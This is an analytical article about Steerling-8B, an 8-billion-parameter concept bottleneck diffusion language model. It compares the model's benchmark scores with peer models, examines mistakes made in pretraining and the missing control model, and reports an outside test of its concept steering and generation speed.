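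The evidence that more data improves the names is also mixed. Alignment rose with training tokens among the small models. In the run that produced Steerling-8B, it peaked near 4 in the first third, then slipped to 3.73 as training continued. During part of that run, Madsen and colleagues gradually replaced correct concept labels with the model's own scores and masked more of the text, which may have caused the decline. The fits also give different limits for alignment in diffusion models, 3.92 when based on compute and 5, the highest possible rating, when based on parameters and tokens.

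## How does an 8-billion-parameter concept bottleneck model compare with ordinary models?

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scores about six points lower on average than ordinary models of its size, and about twelve points lower after instruction tuning. Guide Labs did not train an otherwise identical model without the concept module, so it is unclear how much of either gap comes from the module.

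The company released the model's weights in February 2026 and its technical report in June. Pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens took 320 A100 processors about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 processor-hours. Mid-training added 150 billion tokens, for a total of 1.35 trillion.

### The base model

Madsen and colleagues compare the base model, before instruction tuning, with six open models on seven benchmarks. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA test everyday reasoning, MMLU has exam questions from many academic subjects, and ARC-C has school science questions. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems at school and competition level. The second column gives each model's approximate training compute as a multiple of Steerling-8B's. The scores are percentages, and the benchmarks run from Steerling-8B's largest average gap to its smallest:

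| Model | Compute | MMLU | WinoGrande | MATH | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-C | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 64.2 | 8.0 | 70.3 | 75.9 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 45.9 | 72.5 | 4.3 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 46.3 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 70.5 | 6.0 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 65.9 | 74.8 | 31.4 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
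| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 63.7 | 77.2 | 19.1 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 24.3 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 53.2 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 65.4 | 77.3 | 16.0 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Average of the six | | 58.9 | 74.1 | 16.9 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 57.8 |

The overall gap of 6.2 points is about 11% of the peers' average, consistent with the developers' claim that the model is within roughly 10% of its peers. The gap is largest on MMLU, at 12.5 points on average and 19 points against LLaMA3 8B. On WinoGrande it is 9.9 points, which is large for a test where guessing scores 50%. The gap is two or three points on PIQA and ARC-C, and it disappears on GSM8K.

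Madsen and colleagues also write that the model outperforms others trained with comparable compute. Its average is higher than those of LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. LLaDA 8B, which used about as much compute as those two, is ten points ahead of the bottleneck model.

The table doesn't include programming, one of Steerling-8B's weakest subjects. The model solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval and 11.0% of those in MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Most of the peers' scores come from their developers' reports, so the tests may not have been identical. For example, OLMo 2's 79.8 on ARC-C is more than 26 points above every other model's score in the table, perhaps because the test format was different. Without OLMo 2, Steerling-8B would be three points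 ahead of the remaining peers on ARC-C.

### After instruction tuning

Madsen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, on a dataset of example dialogues made for OLMo 3. Two benchmarks are new here: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The columns are again in order of the gap:

| Model | ARC-C | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Average |
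|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 50.5 | 49.2 | 44.6 | 17.4 | 10.4 | 29.5 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 57.3 | 29.0 | 44.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 28.4 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.4 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 21.3 | 15.8 | 26.6 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 88.5 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 37.0 | 26.6 | 31.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 82.4 | 78.3 | 68.4 | 41.9 | 29.6 | 31.9 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 79.7 | 74.6 | 61.1 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 36.4 | 51.7 |
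| Average of the five | 71.5 | 64.7 | 57.5 | 27.6 | 20.2 | 31.0 | 45.4 |

The gap has grown to 11.8 points because instruction tuning helped the five peers more than it helped Steerling-8B, not because of the new benchmarks. On the four benchmarks in both tables, tuning raised the peers' scores by an average of 10.7 points and Steerling-8B's by 0.9.

Part of the peers' gain may come from a change in scoring. Base models often answer multiple-choice questions by assigning a probability to each option, whereas instruction-tuned models have to write the answer out. That could explain why LLaDA rose from 45.9 to 88.5 on ARC-C. But GSM8K is not multiple-choice, and the peers still gained 21 points on it while Steerling-8B gained only five. DeepSeek 7B went from 27 points behind Steerling-8B on that test to almost 14 points ahead.

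Madsen and colleagues consider the result competitive for the compute used but don't explain why the model gained so little. They copied the learning rate and batch size from LLaDA, whose instruction tuning went much better, so those settings may not suit Steerling-8B. The concept losses stayed on during instruction tuning and might also have interfered, but testing that would require a run without them.

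### Less compute, or the diffusion design?

Every peer in the base-model table used more compute than Steerling-8B, but compute predicts their scores poorly. LLaMA3 8B used 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, yet its average score is lower than that of LLaDA 8B, which used about twice as much as Steerling-8B. The three peers that used about twice Steerling-8B's compute have averages ranging from 48.2 to 61.8. This 13.6-point spread is more than double the gap to be explained, so differences in data and training method evidently matter a lot.

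The multiples are rough. According to Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B*, the comparison models used 2 to 7 times as much data and 2 to 10 times as much compute. In the later report, the compute range is 2 to 16 times. Different choices of comparison models could explain some of the change.

The diffusion design could also lower the scores. An autoregressive model learns from predicting every token in a text, but a diffusion model learns only from predicting the masked tokens, which are about half of them when the masking rate varies evenly between 0 and 1. The diffusion model may therefore need more text to learn the same amount.

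This handicap need not be large, since LLaDA is also a diffusion model and has the second-highest average in the table. LLaDA matches Steerling-8B on HellaSwag and scores slightly lower on PIQA and ARC-C. Nearly all of its lead comes from MMLU, WinoGrande and the two mathematics tests, where it scores 11 to 26 points higher.

However, Steerling-8B uses a different kind of diffusion from LLaDA, which lets every token use information from the whole text. In Steerling-8B, a token can use later tokens only within its own block of 64. This lets the model store and reuse its results for finished blocks, as autoregressive models do. Madsen and colleagues argue that the restriction does not reduce the model's expressive power, since other researchers had generated text block by block from an unrestricted model with little loss of quality. Their argument is reasonable, but they have no 8-billion-parameter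 model that would test it.

### What went wrong in pretraining

A mistake in training explains at least part of the weakness on MMLU. Diffusion training masks some of the tokens, and Madsen and colleagues steadily raised the typical masking rate from 20% to 80% over the run. MMLU and WinoGrande scores peaked around the midpoint, as the rate approached 50%, and then fell. By the end, the MMLU score had dropped about a quarter from its peak to 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

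They tested this diagnosis by continuing from the final pretraining checkpoint for 10 billion tokens, once with masking rates around 80% and once with rates spread evenly. They then used even masking for the whole of mid-training:

| Stage | MMLU | WinoGrande | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 29.8 | 59.6 | 14.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 billion more tokens, heavy masking | 28.0 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
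| 10 billion more tokens, even masking | 41.6 | 62.8 | 32.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Full mid-training, 150 billion tokens | 46.4 | 64.2 | 44.4 | 8.5 | 11.0 |

The MMLU result is convincing evidence that heavy masking hurt that score. After training on less than 1% as much text as in pretraining, the score rose by almost 12 points with even masking but didn't rise with heavy masking. The model had probably kept much of what it knew but become worse at using it. WinoGrande reached 62.8 under both schedules, so this comparison doesn't support blaming the masking for its decline.

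The model lost a quarter of its peak MMLU score, which implies a peak of about 40%. Its final score of 46.4% is higher, so mid-training more than reversed the measured decline. But that score can't show how much the model would have learned from the second half of pretraining with a better schedule, and this lost learning could explain part of the remaining 19-point gap with LLaMA3.

The second problem was the data. Only about 2% of the pretraining tokens came from dedicated mathematics collections and 7% from code. Madsen and colleagues ran tests every 50 billion tokens but didn't cover either subject, so they discovered the weakness only after pretraining. They note that another group training diffusion models on the same web corpus had reported a similar shortfall, which suggests that the concept module wasn't the main cause.

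More data quickly fixed the weakness in school mathematics. In one experiment, training on 10 billion more tokens, half of them mathematics, raised the GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.1, nearly the same as after the full mid-training. Mid-training also explains why Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on GSM8K in the table of base models, since its earlier score was about the same as theirs.

The evidence is weaker for code. Training on 10 billion tokens of code alone raised the HumanEval score only from 4.9 to 6.1, and full mid-training, which included about 31 billion tokens of code, raised it to 8.5. A shortage of code in pretraining may still explain the low score, but adding code afterwards did not improve coding results as quickly as adding mathematics improved math results.

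### Overlap between named and unnamed concepts

The third problem affected the explanations more than the benchmark scores. If an unnamed concept also encodes "hospital", an explanation may give the named concept too little credit, and turning down the named concept will leave the unnamed one unchanged.

The independence loss, which measures this overlap, stayed low for two thirds of pretraining and then rose sharply:

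| Stage | Overlap (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Peak during pretraining | about 2.7 |
| End of pretraining | 1.91 |
| End of mid-training | 1.55 |
| After instruction tuning | 2.86 |

Madsen and colleagues link the rise to masking becoming heavy when the model was already relying more on its own concept scores and less on the correct labels. Their earlier tests, which used models with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 30 billion tokens, did not show the problem. In the full run, the overlap appeared only after about 800 billion tokens.

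In mid-training they changed the penalty so that it also discouraged overlap between the named concepts and the residual. This reduced the overlap by 19%, but instruction tuning then raised it above the pretraining peak, so the version of the model that people are most likely to talk to has the most overlap. They describe the change during instruction tuning as a decrease in the loss, although their figures show an increase. They suggest the overlap rose because the concepts in an answer often differ from those in the question before it, which would make them harder to predict, but they have not tested this.

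### The missing control

The technical report doesn't describe an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same tokens and with the same masking as Steerling-8B but without the concept module. The models without concepts that it does describe were trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 1/760 of what Steerling-8B used.

If such a model averaged 52 on the seven base benchmarks, the module would account for less than half a point of the six-point gap, and the data, the compute and the masking would account for the rest. If it averaged 58, the module would account for the entire gap, but the published table would be the same.

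One part of the training method does have a full-size control. In mid-training, the model was trained to respond when someone adds a concept to its hidden state. Madsen and colleagues ran the same 10-billion-token experiment with and without this steering training, and the scores on five benchmarks changed by between −1.6 and +1.4 points. Steering training therefore seems to do little harm to benchmark scores. But both versions had the concept module, so the experiment can't measure the module's own effect on scores.

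The developers read the results as evidence that a model can be both interpretable and competitive. Madsen and colleagues rely on the small paired models for their claim that the loss in performance doesn't grow with scale, and take Steerling-8B's benchmark scores as a sign that the approach works at a useful size.

A sceptic could answer that Steerling-8B is well behind LLaDA, the peer closest to it in design and budget. The sceptic could add that the pairs are far too small to predict what happens at 8 billion parameters, as the overlap problem showed. The choice of peers also favours Steerling-8B, because neither table includes OLMo 3, even though Madsen and colleagues use OLMo 3's instruction data and take two of OLMo 2's scores from the OLMo 3 report.

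The developers' weaker claim, that a language model of this size can have a concept module and still work reasonably well, is hard to dispute. The model scores about as well as LLaDA on HellaSwag and better on PIQA and ARC-C, which would be surprising if the module did severe damage. But nothing published so far rules out that the module could lower scores by several points. The mistakes in pretraining make it harder to tell whether the module contributed to the low scores.

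According to the release post, *Steerling-8B*, removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, a model trained without a residual did much worse. The two results are compatible, because a model can use the residual while it learns and depend on it less later. Even without the residual, the finished model still has its unnamed concepts, and the post does not test removing those.

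The same post reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text. The library is so large that, if this figure also applies to ranking concepts within a single passage, a concept that is present would still rank below about 1,300 absent ones on average.

### Tests outside Guide Labs

In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026), an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, describes running the February version on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer with 128 GB of memory. Morishige found no independent benchmark results at the time, and it is unclear whether any have appeared since. The article is a hands-on trial rather than an evaluation, but it includes several measurements that the developers do not give.

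In the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", named concepts made up only 7% to 18% of the concept contribution at each token, and unnamed concepts supplied the rest. One sentence is very little evidence, and Morishige does not give the formula for this share. By the developers' own measure, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 85% of a prediction. If the share is typical and comparable with that measure, named concepts would account for roughly 6% to 15% of a prediction.

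Some of the named concepts matched the words well. The strongest concept at the word "popular" promoted "popular" and "famous", with a score of 0.98. At "Python", the strongest concept promoted programming terms such as "TypeInfo", which is related to the language but wouldn't help a reader much.

Steering also worked in an informal trial. Given the start of a sentence about renting an apartment, the model wrote about location and public transport. When Morishige strengthened a concept for landlord-tenant law, the model wrote about unpaid rent and eviction instead. At settings of 3 or higher, the text degenerated into repeated tokens, and Morishige recommends staying between about 1 and 1.5.

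### Speed and memory

The model used 16.3 GB of memory in Morishige's trial. Almost all of that is the weights, since 8.4 billion parameters at two bytes each take up nearly 17 GB. The concept module's 330 million parameters take up only about 0.7 GB, so the model needs little more memory than an ordinary one of its size. A separate feature traces outputs back to similar training passages. For this, Madsen and colleagues built a compressed index of the pretraining data that takes up about 808 GB on disk.

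Generation was slow, and slower for longer texts:

| Tokens generated | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9 seconds | 3.0 |
| 100 | 44.6 seconds | 2.2 |
| 154 | 101.1 seconds | 1.5 |

Morishige calls this considerably slower than an autoregressive model of the same size, but did not time one on the same machine. Morishige attributes the slowness mainly to the software, which did not yet have an efficient implementation of attention, the step in which tokens draw on information from one another. PyTorch, the underlying software library, also did not officially support the DGX Spark's processor. These speeds therefore reflect the state of the software in March 2026 more than the effect of concept bottlenecks. Steering three concepts at once added only about 0.3 seconds.

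Diffusion models can in principle fill in several tokens at once, which would make them faster. But for their benchmarks, Madsen and colleagues ran the network once per token and filled in only the position where the model was most confident. They report no generation speeds for this method or a faster one, so the module's effect on speed is also unmeasured.
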